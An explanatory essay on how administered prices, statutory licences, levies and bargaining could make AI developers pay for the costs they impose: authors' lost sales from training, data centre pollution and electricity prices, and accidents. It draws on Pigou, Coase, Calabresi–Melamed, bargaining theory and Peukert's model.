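# Administered Prices and Bargaining as Ways to Make AI Developers Pay for the Costs They Impose

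## The costs at issue and the ways of charging for them

An external cost, or externality, is a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in the decision to carry it out. When a factory empties waste into a river, for example, the owner and customers decide how much to make, but the people who fish downstream bear part of the cost. A firm internalizes the cost once it has to bear it, because it then takes the cost into account in its decisions. A government can bring this about with an administered price, which a law, regulator, tribunal or board sets in place of the buyer and seller. The alternative is to let the firm and the people who bear the cost negotiate. The two approaches are called Pigouvian and Coasean, after the economists Arthur Pigou and Ronald Coase, and much of the argument about making AI developers pay continues the dispute between their followers.

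### Creative work, power and accidents

To build a language model, a developer copies a vast amount of text, much of it under copyright, and adjusts the model until it predicts that text well. Most of the writers have received no payment, and many now also compete with books that such models helped to write. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers one measure of that competition, in self-published fiction on Amazon. The researchers ran an AI-text detector over the full text of 14,419 genre novels published between January 2023 and March 2026 and matched each book to its daily sales. In a fifth of the books, the detector flagged more than a quarter of the text, and those books earned 11.3% of the revenue.

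Chakrabarty and colleagues' headline finding is that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold. This comparison is limited because the sample includes only books released since January 2023. It starts almost empty and accumulates older titles, which usually sell less and would pull down the average even without AI. A second comparison avoids the problem by counting only what each book earned from pre-orders to its ninetieth day on sale. On that measure, books with no detected AI text earned less in the 2025 cohort than in the 2023 cohort in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common, and where earnings rose 35%. However, earnings rose across the board in 2024, which steady crowding-out alone does not explain. Chakrabarty and colleagues call the evidence associational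 and add that readers may be better off with more choice and lower prices.

Data centres impose two different costs on their neighbours, pollution and higher electricity bills. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and powered part of it with on-site gas turbines, which ran before the county health department had granted an air permit. (The company said temporary units did not need one.) Turbines like these emit nitrogen oxides, an ingredient of smog, which people nearby breathe whether or not they have ever used xAI's chatbot. PJM, which runs the wholesale power market across all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions that pay power stations to be available when demand peaks, and customers bear the cost through their electricity bills. The price for 2025–26 was roughly nine times the previous year's, and the market's independent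 monitor named data centres as the main reason.

Blame is not always easy to assign. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, cites a newspaper story about a couple whose taps ran dry near a Meta data centre. It points out that their water trouble started before the centre was operating.

The third kind of cost comes from accidents and misuse. In March 2018 a test car running on Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not a customer, and Uber settled with her family afterwards. Nobody could have negotiated with her in advance, because nobody knew she would be the victim. Misuse puts another person between the developer and the harm. In 2024 fraudsters used faked video of company executives to persuade an employee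 of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million. The fraudsters are primarily responsible for repaying that money, and it is much harder to decide whether the maker of a tool they used should owe any of it.

### Harm, or only competition

Turbine exhaust harms the health of people who breathe it, whatever happens to prices. Economists call this a real externality. A pecuniary externality harms people only through prices and lost sales. Suppose a novelist sells 1,000 copies at $5, and a wave of cheap rivals forces the price down to $3. On those 1,000 copies, the novelist loses $2,000 and readers save the same amount. Some people who would not have paid $5 will now buy at $3, so there is a net gain. A charge designed to drive out the rivals would restore the novelist's income at the readers' expense. For the same reason, most economists would say that a bakery is owed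 nothing when it loses trade to a new bakery across the street.

Part of the rise in PJM's prices belongs in the same class, because data centres bid up the price and power stations gain what households lose. The cost is different when a utility builds a substation for one data centre and bills everyone for it, because the substation uses up steel and labour, and the billing rules shift that cost onto other people.

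The Department of Justice compares novelists to the bakery rather than to the Memphis residents. Its lawyers argue that competition counts as copyright harm only where a new work gives readers enough of the old one's protected expression to replace it. On the opposite view, they say, Joan Didion would have owed Ernest Hemingway something every time she published, because as a teenager she typed out his stories to learn how the sentences worked. Some writers' groups agree with the department, including the Authors Alliance, which called the effect "ordinary competition" (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Users also gain a great deal from AI. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, cites an estimate that Americans gain about $97 billion a year from AI beyond what they pay for it, compared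 with $7 billion in industry revenue.

The reply is that the bakery arithmetic leaves out the incentive to write books. As Lutes (2025) explains in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, a creative work costs a lot to make and almost nothing to copy, so free competition from copiers would drive its price towards zero and the author would never recover the outlay. Copyright exists to keep the price above the cost of copying. If the novelist's lost $2,000 would have paid for the next novel, and that novel never appears, readers lose too, and the pecuniary loss becomes a real one. Peukert reports evidence that creators who learn that their work was used in AI training produce less afterwards. However, AI could also increase creative output. In a chapter of Lutes's volume, Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel allow that it may let authors realise unusual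 ideas faster and more cheaply.

Judge Vince Chhabria made the legal version of this reply in *Kadrey v. Meta* in 2025. Under this theory, called market dilution, human authors do not face ordinary rivals, because the developer copied their books to build the product that floods their market. Chhabria thought that developers would generally need to pay, although the authors in that case offered almost no evidence of dilution and lost. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that AI-written novels also take sales from authors whose books no developer copied, and that copyright gives those authors nothing. A charge based on copying will therefore miss some of the people who lose sales.

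One argument for payment does not depend on lost sales. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, ask whether the people whose work trained these systems will share in the value the systems create. By that reasoning, an author whose sales rose could still have a claim. For anyone who cares mainly about efficiency, the main question is how much new human work will go unmade. The Amazon figures do not show this, because they record only what books earned and leave out the books that authors gave up on.

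### From private contract to tax

The ways of charging developers run from arrangements in which both sides can walk away to ones in which neither can.

| Mechanism | Who sets the price | Who may refuse | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private contract | The two parties | Either party | The owner who signed |
| Collective licence: one licence covering many owners' works | A collecting society (a body that collects for many owners) and the developer | An owner, by staying out; the developer | The society, which shares it among members |
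| Bargaining backed by arbitration | The parties, or an arbitrator if they fail to agree | Either may refuse an offer, but not the arbitrator's award | The party that bargained |
| Statutory licence: a legal right to use works at a set rate | A royalty board | Not the owner; the developer only by leaving the works alone | Rightsholders, usually through a collecting society |
| Levy: a compulsory charge, usually paid into a fund | A law or an agency | Nobody who carries on the activity | A fund for a stated group |
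| Tax | The legislature | Nobody who carries on the activity | The treasury |

Actual schemes can fall between the rows. When ASCAP, the American society that licenses public performances of music, cannot agree a fee with a broadcaster, a federal judge sets one. Electricity tariffs, the rates that regulators approve for utilities, resemble the statutory licence because the price is public and the household has no say in whether the data centre connects. Damages for an accident are also a price, which a court sets after the event.

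Writers' bargaining power depends on whether developers need their permission. American law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use". If training qualifies, an author who turns down a developer's offer gets nothing, and this fallback, known as the threat point, shapes any deal. The question is open. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, the parties in the OpenAI litigation asked Judge Sidney Stein in September to decide it without a trial. Outsiders filed 56 briefs, and Kang reports that at least 44 of them dealt with market dilution. Authors gained some leverage elsewhere on 29 September 2026, when a federal appeals court rejected a fair-use defence by Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, against Thomson Reuters. Madigan (2026), writing from the copyright owners' side in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have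 Generative AI Defendants Worried*, took the ruling as a warning to the makers of generative models. However, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case.

### Running cost, capture and who ends up paid

Any mechanism in the table has to answer for what it costs to run, who captures it, and who ends up with the money.

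Most of the running cost of a negotiated scheme consists of transaction costs: finding the other parties, agreeing terms, then monitoring and enforcing them. Lutes separates "bounded" models, such as a program that learns to suggest plots for one television series from that series' scripts, from "unbounded" ones, such as a model that learns from text scraped across the web. The developer of the first can be left to negotiate with a single owner, but the developer of the second would have to deal with millions, many of them impossible to identify. Where the law requires every owner's consent, an owner may also hold out, delaying or refusing consent to extract a larger share.

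Large copyright owners have still signed contracts. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports about 280 licensing deals by April 2026. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar, thinks licensing does not extend beyond these owners. Any single book or post adds almost nothing to a model, so only large collections are worth negotiating over, and even those are small compared with the training data. Sag and a co-author estimate that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) on which Meta trained its Llama 3 model.

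A collective licence reduces the number of negotiations, but the money still has to be divided. ASCAP can divide its income because it has data on which songs people play, and it sends nothing to members who have earned less than it costs to pay them, which is $1 for a direct deposit. Nobody can yet trace a model's output back to particular works. Sag concludes that a society for AI training would have to split its pot equally among everyone who ever posted anything, that individual authors would see no money, and that the scheme would work more like a tax. Whether authors would see any money depends on the size of the pot. A billion dollars split among 100 million claimants is $10 each, which is above ASCAP's threshold, though finding and verifying that many people could easily use up the $10.

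Lowering transaction costs may also be the wrong remedy. *Market Design for AI* (2026) attributes the problem to the buyer's market power. Creators' works are statistically similar, so a developer can do without any one of them, and a collecting society that only lowers transaction costs leaves creators in the same weak bargaining position. Peukert prefers a statutory licence, under which a developer can train without first finding the rights holders and an independent authority sets the rate.

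That authority then becomes worth influencing. Capture occurs when an organised interest steers a regulator, fund or rate that pays or charges it. A royalty board hears from the same few publishers and developers year after year, while freelance illustrators and chatbot subscribers do not take part. Negotiated payment has a similar problem. The Department of Justice warns that licence fees would flow mostly to old media companies with huge archives, and that only the largest technology firms could afford them. The government declares an interest in American AI dominance at the start of its brief, so its concern for small developers should be discounted somewhat, but its point about archives follows from how much text each owner holds.

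The last of the three questions needs care about both who receives the money and who pays it. The rightsholder who collects is often a publisher or record label, and the author's share depends on a contract signed years earlier. A developer, meanwhile, can recover some or all of a charge by raising its prices. The share it recovers from customers is called pass-through. A firm that pays a $10 million levy and takes in an extra $8 million from subscribers has passed through 80% of it. Peukert holds that users, not AI firms, largely bear copyright royalties, so he judges each policy chiefly by its effect on users.

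### Changing conduct and making good the loss

A charge can change what a developer does or compensate the people the developer has harmed, and advocates of charges often assume that doing one also does the other. A tax on each tonne of nitrogen oxides from the Memphis turbines would give the company a reason to fit better controls, even if the government spent all the revenue elsewhere. The neighbours would then get cleaner air but no compensation. A fixed yearly payment into a residents' fund would compensate them but give the company no reason to run the turbines less. Damages after an accident can do both if the victim can prove the cause and the company can pay.

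With creative work the two aims can conflict. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that sells both human and AI-generated content. Without compensation, a creator takes part only if selling her own work makes it worthwhile. If she receives a share of the revenue from AI content, that share can cover her costs, which lets the platform shift demand from her work to AI content. A payment intended to keep people reading human authors can therefore have the opposite effect. The creator may well end up better off, and total surplus can rise while consumers lose.

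A payment scheme must also settle which authors to pay. Authors whose books were used to train the models have the obvious grievance, but paying them does not by itself lead to new books. Peukert would direct the money to new work because, in Peukert's view, copyright exists to encourage creation, not to insure the income from existing work. Under a scheme that followed this strictly, a novelist whose 2019 book went into a training set, and who has since given up writing because it no longer pays, would get nothing.

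## Economic theory: when bargaining works and when a set price works better

Arthur Pigou made the case for corrective charges in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). In one of his examples, sparks from steam engines set fire to woods beside railway lines. British railway companies usually owed the owners of the woods nothing, so the companies had no financial reason to consider fires when deciding how many trains to run. Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) gives figures for a version of the example in which crops burn. Coase wanted to refute Pigou, but the figures also show how a charge works.

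Suppose one daily train provides services worth $150 a year and costs $50 to run, and a second adds services worth $100 for another $50. Each train also burns $60 of farmers' crops. The company runs both, because the second brings in $50 more than it costs to run. Including the crops, however, the second train costs $110 and provides only $100 of services. If the government charges the company $60 a train, the company drops the second and keeps the first, which is the best outcome for the railway and the farmers combined. Economists call this charge a Pigouvian tax. It equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to other people.

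### Why the victims need not receive the money

The tax has this effect whether the government gives the $60 to the farmers or spends it on schools. Paying the farmers can make things worse. A farmer who receives the market price for every burned crop no longer cares whether it burns, and will plant right up to the track. Suppose this doubles the damage to $120 a train. The first train earns $100 above its running cost, so the railway cannot afford the compensation and closes. On Coase's figures, the country would have been $20 a year better off with both trains running and the farmers uncompensated.

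Coase took this as a reason to doubt that the railway should pay at all. In *The Theory of Environmental Policy* (1975), the economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates instead argued for keeping the charge but not compensating the victims. The railway then pays for the damage it does, while the farmers still bear their own losses and so have a reason to plant somewhere else. Compensation preserves this incentive only if its size does not depend on what the victim does, as with an equal sum for everyone who owned land by the line on some past date.

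The argument applies fairly directly to people who live near a data centre's gas turbines. A monthly payment for living near the exhaust would encourage some people to stay and others to move in. A royalty on every work in a training set would similarly encourage people to publish works just to collect it, and a language model can write them by the thousand. But copyright exists partly to get more books written, so extra books are an intended result, unlike extra crops beside the railway. The case against paying victims is therefore much weaker for authors than for neighbours, as long as the scheme's administrator can tell books from filler.

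Coase's other objection was that nobody has the information to set the charge correctly. In his example, a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year, and a device costing $90 a year would stop it. But the neighbours could avoid the smoke by moving, which would cost them $40 a year. A tax of $100 leads the factory to buy the device, spending $90 to prevent harm that the neighbours could have avoided for $40. The right tax is $40, the cost of the cheapest remedy, and Coase was "unable to imagine" how an agency could collect the data to find it.

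An agency could also limit the quantity of smoke instead of setting its price. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, showed that the two methods give the same result with full information. They differ when the regulator is unsure what it costs firms to cut back, because a price leaves the amount of pollution uncertain and a limit leaves the cost uncertain. Weitzman's extreme case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights, where an official who only sets a price for planes may get too few. In general, the advantage of a price over a limit is σ²(C″ + B″)/2C″², where σ² measures the uncertainty about the cost of cutting one more unit, C″ is how steeply that cost rises, and B″, a negative number, is how steeply the benefit of cutting one more unit falls. A price does better when the cost of cutting one more unit rises faster than the benefit falls. Newell and Pizer,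 in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, applied the rule to greenhouse gases and found that a price yields several times the expected net benefits of a limit. The rule favours a tax on a data centre's carbon emissions, but a limit on any pollutant that becomes dangerous above a certain concentration. Weitzman remarked in a footnote that an agency with power over prices might be more flexible than a legislature that sets quantities, and more likely to give in to special interests.

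### Coase on bargaining and what it costs

Coase thought that Pigou's followers were wrong to ask how to restrain whoever causes a harm, because restraining them harms them too. In one of his cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Stopping the machinery would mean more medical care and fewer sweets, so the better choice depends on which is worth more. On this view, a ban on training AI models on novels would also harm people, including those who would have used the models.

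Coase then asked what happens if the two sides can bargain at no cost. A rancher's cattle stray into a neighbour's field, and a third steer would destroy $3 of crops. If the law makes the rancher liable, keeping the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If it does not, the farmer will pay him up to $3 not to keep it, and he gives up that money if he does. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. The law determines who pays whom but does not affect the size of the herd.

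Economists later named this the Coase theorem, and many people cite it as an argument for leaving external costs to private negotiation. Medema (2020) points out in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* that Coase did not set out to offer a theorem. For Coase, costless bargaining was "little more than a convenient fiction" for exposing the flaws in the Pigouvian approach. Most of the 1960 article deals with cases where the transaction costs of bargaining are high and can easily exceed the gain.

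When they do, Coase saw several alternatives. One owner can buy all the rights involved, which removes the need to bargain, as when one person owns a whole valley. Publishers and record labels have already done something like this with copyright, which is one reason developers sign contracts with them and not with individual writers. The government can also regulate, or everyone can put up with the harm. Coase thought economists overrated regulation, but that it was particularly likely to help where smoke affects many people.

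Coase also noticed that the law had created Pigou's railway problem. Under the common law, a company that ran steam engines without authority from Parliament had to pay for the fires they caused. The railway companies were exempt because Parliament had given them that authority. Similarly, whether authors bear the cost of AI training depends on a legal choice, which in the United States is the scope of fair use.

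Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, observed that people's wealth affects what they will pay, so even when bargaining costs nothing, who starts with the right can change the outcome as well as who pays whom. A poet might turn down a developer's highest offer of $500 for permission to train on her poems, yet not have $500 to pay the developer not to. The training would then go ahead only if the developer started with the right.

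### The right to refuse

Calabresi and Melamed's main contribution was to separate the question of who holds a right from the question of how the law protects it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it on payment of a price that a court or agency sets. Private contracts depend on a property rule, while statutory licences and accident damages are liability rules. (For some rights, such as personal freedom, the law forbids sale altogether.)

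They explained the need for liability rules with an imaginary tract of land called Guidacres. A thousand people each own a parcel that they value at $8,000, so the land is worth $8 million to them. A nearby town of 100,000 people would pay $100 each, or $10 million, to turn it into a park. The sale would leave $2 million to share, but each owner has a reason to hold out for more. If enough of them ask for more than $10,000, there will be no park. The town also has a problem, because any resident can claim not to care about parks and hope that the others will pay. Residents who tried to raise money to pay a data centre to run cleaner turbines would face the same freeloading problem.

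If the government can value the land and force the sale, owners gain nothing by holding out. But when an owner says his parcel is worth $12,000 to him, nobody can tell whether he is bluffing or loves the place. Governments usually pay the market price, knowing that it will be too little for some owners and too much for others. A set price therefore avoids deals that fail because people hide what they want, but officials have to guess at the price and can get it wrong.

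### One developer and one owner

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on one owner's archive. The archive is worth v to the developer, and its use costs the owner c, perhaps through lost sales. Both v and c are equally likely to be any figure between 0 and 1, in millions of dollars, and each side knows only its own figure. If every deal with v above c went ahead, the average gain would be 1/6, counting pairs with no worthwhile deal as zero.

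Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when both sides can walk away and neither can be sure beforehand that a deal is worthwhile, no form of bargaining can complete every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. An owner with a low cost gains by claiming a higher one, and a developer gains by understating the archive's value, so some good deals fail. In this example, the smallest subsidy that would let all the good deals go through is 1/6, as much as the deals are worth.

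Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a deal only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. One simple procedure that achieves this is for both sides to write down a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the developer's price is higher. When each side plays its best response to the other, the owner writes 2c/3 + 1/4 and the developer writes 2v/3 + 1/12. If the archive is worth 0.6 to the developer and costs the owner 0.5, the owner asks for 0.58, the developer offers 0.48, and the deal fails, although both would have gained from trading at 0.55.

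The average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from d = 1/4 to 1, where d = v − c. This equals 9/64, or 84% of the 1/6 that would result if every worthwhile deal went through. Seven in sixteen worthwhile deals fail, but each would have produced a gain of less than 1/4.

Now suppose the developer can use the archive under a statutory licence for 1/2, the average owner's cost. The developer pays whenever v is above 1/2, and the owner cannot refuse. The average gain is the integral of v − 1/2 from 1/2 to 1, which is 1/8, or 75% of the full amount. In a quarter of the licensed uses, the use costs the owner more than it is worth to the developer. Developers with values below 1/2 don't use the archive, even where the owner would have accepted less.

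Bargaining therefore does better, but only by 1/64. If negotiating costs the two sides 1/64 more than the licence costs to run, that advantage disappears. The ranking also depends on how much owners differ, because a single rate suits them better when they are more alike. According to *Optional Law in Property*, many later articles have disputed Calabresi and Melamed's view that property rules are more efficient when transaction costs are low.

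The two arrangements differ much more in who gains than in the total gain. Under the licence, the payment equals the average owner's cost, so owners as a group gain nothing and the developer gets the whole gain of 1/8. Under bargaining, each side gains about 0.07 on average. Owners therefore have an obvious reason to want the right to refuse, even if many deals fail as a result.

### Many owners

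With more owners, the comparison reverses. Suppose the developer needs the archives of several owners and any one of them can block the project. Let v now be the value per archive, and suppose it is 0.75. The owners' costs average 0.5, so for a large group the project is almost certainly worthwhile. If the developer offers each owner the entire 0.75, each accepts with a probability of 75%. The chance that ten owners all accept is 5.6%, and for twenty it is 0.3%.

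The table uses the earlier case in which v can be anything between 0 and 1. In the middle column, the developer makes every owner the same offer, chosen to maximise its expected profit, and the project goes ahead only if all of them accept. In the last column, the developer can use each archive under a licence priced at 1/2. Both columns show the gains as a share of what a perfectly informed planner would achieve.

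| Owners who must agree | One offer to all, each free to refuse | Statutory licence at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 51% | 86% |
| 10 | 14% | 97% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 99.7% |

The licence works better with more owners because errors cancel out. A rate of 1/2 is often far from one owner's cost but almost always close to the average cost of a hundred owners. The rate is still wrong for most individual owners, and about half lose more than they receive and have no way to object under the licence.

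A cleverer procedure could do better than a single offer. However, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that when everyone must agree and each person's valuation is private and independent of the others', the probability that a worthwhile project goes ahead falls towards zero as the number of people grows. They give an example in which this happens even though everybody knows the project is worthwhile. Kominers and Weyl (2010), in *Concordance among Holdouts*, explain why. In a large group, one owner's answer hardly affects whether the deal happens, so a willing owner risks very little by pretending to be reluctant. The buyer therefore has to pay everyone close to the most that any owner could want. In the archive example, that is nearly 1 for each archive, although the average owner would lose only 0.5.

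The holdout argument applies when a buyer needs every piece. Kominers and Weyl trace this point to the nineteenth-century economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot. When sellers offer substitutes, adding sellers lowers prices, but when each owns an essential component, adding sellers raises prices and eventually prevents trade. Most training texts are substitutes for one another. Before training, a developer can leave out a novelist who refuses, and the novelist's problem is a low price, as *Market Design for AI* argued. After training, the developer cannot easily remove one book from the model. If a court would block the whole model at the request of any single owner, every owner can hold out. The holdout argument for a statutory licence is therefore much stronger for works that developers have already used than for works they might use next.

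AI agents that negotiate on behalf of creators, as Jurcys and Fenwick propose, would make it cheaper to find owners and agree on terms, but they would not reduce holdout. The calculations above assume that negotiating costs nothing. The losses arise because each side has reason to hide information, and an agent that serves its owner well will hide the same information. Jurcys and Fenwick also expect the agents to create other problems, including collusion.

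Kominers and Weyl suggest a compromise between letting any owner veto a sale and forcing owners to sell. Each owner receives a fixed share of the buyer's offer, and an owner whose objection changes the outcome pays a tax equal to the loss this causes the other owners. Suppose three owners with equal shares receive an offer of 1.5, or 0.5 each, and selling would cost them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The first two would gain a total of 0.4 from the sale, and the third would lose 0.3. The third could block the sale by overstating its cost, but it would then owe a tax of 0.4, so it does better to accept. If the third owner's cost were 1, it would lose 0.5 by selling, so blocking would be worth the tax. Blocking would also be the right result, because the three costs would total 1.6, more than the offer.

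The scheme protects the owners as a group but each owner only roughly. Someone also has to set each owner's share beforehand, which for training data raises the same problem as dividing a collecting society's income. Leaving every owner with a veto is not a solution either, but Kominers and Weyl (2012), in *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements*, warn that forced sales can encourage wasteful and unfair projects.

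### What a wrong rate costs

The licence results so far assume a well-chosen rate. In the one-owner example, a rate of r gives an average gain of r(1 − r)/2, or 3r(1 − r) as a share of the full gains. That share is 75% at the best rate, 72% at 0.4 or 0.6, 56% at 0.25 or 0.75, and 27% at 0.1 or 0.9. A small error by the board therefore reduces the gains very little, but a large one can lose most of them.

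The rate affects the division of the money far more than the total gain. When the rate goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the total gain falls by only 4%, while the developer's gain falls by 36% and owners go from breaking even to a clear profit. Owners as a group do best at 0.75 and the developer does best at zero, so both sides would spend heavily to capture a royalty board and shift the rate. Because the shift makes almost no difference to the total, an outsider who looks only at how much licensing takes place may not notice that anyone has captured the board.

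Victor (2019), in *Reconsidering Compulsory Copyright Licensing*, notes that fair use can be seen as a compulsory licence with a price of zero. In the example, a price of zero produces no gain on average, because the developer uses everything, including archives whose use costs their owners more than it is worth to the developer. That result assumes that the average cost equals the average value. If training on one more novel costs the novelist almost nothing, free use comes close to the best outcome, which is why it matters so much whether AI-written books take sales from human authors.

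### Private societies and set rates

Merges (1996), in *Contracting into liability rules*, argues that legislators should leave owners with the right to refuse, because owners might get better rates by building their own institutions than under a statutory licence. Owners who deal repeatedly with the same users will find individual contracts too expensive and will set up organisations, such as the music societies, to license everyone's work together. Their members know the trade and can revise the price when the market changes. A statutory rate stays the same until someone with the authority changes it, and the American rate for recording a song stayed at two cents for almost seventy years.

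Merges's argument also depends on an asymmetry. Owners who start with a right to refuse can agree to give it up in return for payment, but if the law sets a low rate from the start, users have no reason to agree to pay more.

The historical record is less favourable to private initiative than this suggests. ASCAP has operated since 1941 under a settlement of a government antitrust case, which gives the federal judge power over its fees. American aircraft makers pooled their patents in 1917, but only after the government pressed them to and Congress provided money to buy or seize the patents if necessary. So organisations like these may show what owners build when the alternative is a price set by the state, and it is hard to know how many would exist without that threat. They also remove much of what the right to refuse is supposed to protect. Schovsbo, in *The Necessity to collectivize copyright*,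 argues that collective management shifts copyright from property rules towards liability rules, because individual members no longer decide who may use their work or at what price.

Cournot's distinction between complements and substitutes also applies to collecting societies. When a user needs every owner's work, a society that sells one licence lowers the total price, because separate owners would each add a mark-up without regard to the others. When the works are substitutes, a society that sets a joint price raises the price by stopping its members from competing. Writers of training text would gain from the higher price and the public would pay for part of that gain, which is the standard reason for having a court or regulator supervise these societies.

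The asymmetry in Merges's argument is also weaker than it looks. Lemley (2012), in *Contracting Around Liability Rules*, replies that parties can bargain their way out of a set rate too. The rate then shapes their negotiation, because it is what each side falls back on if they don't agree. The US Copyright Office, as Victor quotes it, found that the statutory rate for music in practice "acts as a ceiling for what the owner may charge."

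Suppose the rate is 0.5, an archive is worth 0.4 to a developer, and its use would cost the owner 0.1. The developer will not pay 0.5, but the two can agree on 0.25. Now suppose the rate is 0.1, the archive is worth 0.3 to the developer, and the owner would lose 0.6. The developer takes the licence and gains 0.2. The owner could offer a little more than that to keep the developer away, but the next developer could demand the same. Bargaining can therefore correct a rate that is too high more easily than one that is too low. A board that is unsure of the right rate has some reason to choose a higher one, at least where a developer needs licences from only a few owners. Where it needs hundreds, each owner can hold out for the full rate, so discounts are unlikely.

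The ceiling is not absolute. Kristelia García's *Super-Statutory Contracting* examines recent copyright deals in which owners subject to a statutory rate obtained more protection than the law gave them. García stresses what the article calls perceived control, an owner's sense of being able to refuse or name a price. If owners care about this for its own sake, a statutory licence that pays them the right amount still leaves them worse off than a contract for the same amount.

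A review of García's article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, argues that the choice between the two kinds of rule should depend mainly on the incentive to invest in new work, and less on the cost of transactions afterwards. The calculations above assume the archives already exist. A licence at the average owner's cost does little to encourage new ones, because it leaves owners with no net reward. Raising the rate to 0.75 would give them about 0.06 on average, nearly as much as bargaining does, but it would cut the total gain to 56%. The right to refuse is therefore a better way to reward authors when one developer deals with one owner, but it gives them almost nothing when a developer needs the agreement of hundreds, because almost no deals happen.

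### Victims nobody can identify in advance

Every arrangement so far assumes that the developer can find the people who will bear the cost, but it cannot identify accident victims in advance. Calabresi and Melamed pointed out that a property right not to suffer accidental injury would require anyone doing something risky to negotiate beforehand with everyone who might be hurt and buy the right to "knock off an arm or a leg." A company testing self-driving cars would have to make an offer to everyone who might cross a road. Negotiating afterwards does not solve the problem, because the victim can always plausibly say that no price would have been enough.

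So the law uses a liability rule, and a court sets the price. Most cases never reach a verdict, but settlements still depend on what a court would award. As Calabresi and Melamed noted, people settle largely because a court will otherwise value the injury for them. When Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family, both sides could estimate what a jury might award. If juries systematically undervalue deaths, settlements will also be too low, and companies will take too little care.

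When it is unclear whether an activity is worth its risks, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. That is not always the developer. In the Arup fraud, the cheapest precaution may well have been a phone call to head office before the transfer. Often nobody can tell who the cheapest avoider is, and then they would put the cost on whoever can most easily persuade that person to act. A developer can write terms for its customers, monitor them and cut off those who break the rules, whereas a pedestrian has no contract with the company whose car might hit them.

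## Models of payment for AI training and for AI risk

The bargaining models above treat each owner's archive as fixed. But much of the worry about AI training concerns work that has not been made yet, and several economists have modelled how different payment schemes would affect it. The most detailed model is in Peukert's study, which came out a few months before the European Parliament's 2026 resolution on copyright and AI.

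### A fund for new work

Peukert separates the stock of existing works from the flow of new ones. Developers can train on the stock today, but it goes out of date, by 1.5% a month in the main calibration. If people create enough new work to make up for this, AI stays as useful as it was. If they create less, users value it less. In symbols, the most that any user would pay for AI is

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

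where D is the stock and σ is the share of it that developers can use. The term μ is the flow of new work as a fraction of the amount that would replace the loss, and it cannot exceed 1. The exponents γ and m set how much gaps in the stock and shortages of new work reduce the value.

AI firms pay a fixed percentage of their sales as a royalty and raise their prices to recover it. Administrators keep 10% and pass the rest to creators. The best rate for society is the lowest one that covers the cost of the missing new work, because a higher rate pays creators more and raises the price of AI without making AI any better.

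The model compares four legal regimes. Under a plain copyright exception, developers can use all works without paying. An exception with opt-out, which resembles current EU law on commercial training, lets owners withdraw their works. A licensing market covers only the works whose owners agree. The fourth regime is the statutory licence.

Peukert estimates demand from an experiment that offered American users money to give up AI. The table gives the results for three cases, in billions of dollars a year.

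| Regime | Users' gain | AI firms' profit | Creators' net income | Overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence at the best rate | 96.7 | 2.3 | almost 0 | 0.2 | 98.8 |
| Licensing market, equal bargaining power | 54.9 | 1.3 | 32.2 | 3.8 | 84.6 |
| Licensing market run for creators' benefit | 25.0 | 0.6 | 43.0 | 5.0 | 63.6 |

The total is $79.8 billion under the plain exception and $73.9 billion under the exception with opt-out. The statutory licence has the highest total, about $14 billion more than the licensing market. Users gain nearly $42 billion from a switch from the licensing market to the statutory licence, and creators lose about $32 billion. Creators receive about $2.2 billion under the licence, which covers the cost of the extra work and leaves them $3 million.

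Peukert calls these figures stylised illustrations and says they "are not policy advice." They also describe American users, although the study advises European legislators. On average, people in six EU countries valued a range of digital services at 64% of the American figure.

### Why the licence comes out ahead

The licensing market does worse in this model because royalties raise the price of AI. On the model's formulas, the price is roughly twenty times what it would be with no royalty, and about a quarter of users give AI up. The usual argument against such a market, that developers cannot find and pay millions of owners, does not explain the result. Overhead is 10% of royalties, so overhead of $3.8 billion means royalties of about $38 billion. AI firms keep $1.3 billion, so the royalty takes about 97% of their sales. That rate is high enough that nearly every owner in the model signs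 up.

This result depends on creators bargaining as a bloc with as much power as the AI firms. By Peukert's count, content owners had signed deals worth at least $300 million in total by September 2025, about 1% of their annual earnings in the model. The calibration is better evidence against letting one powerful collecting society set prices freely than against the scattered private contracts that exist now.

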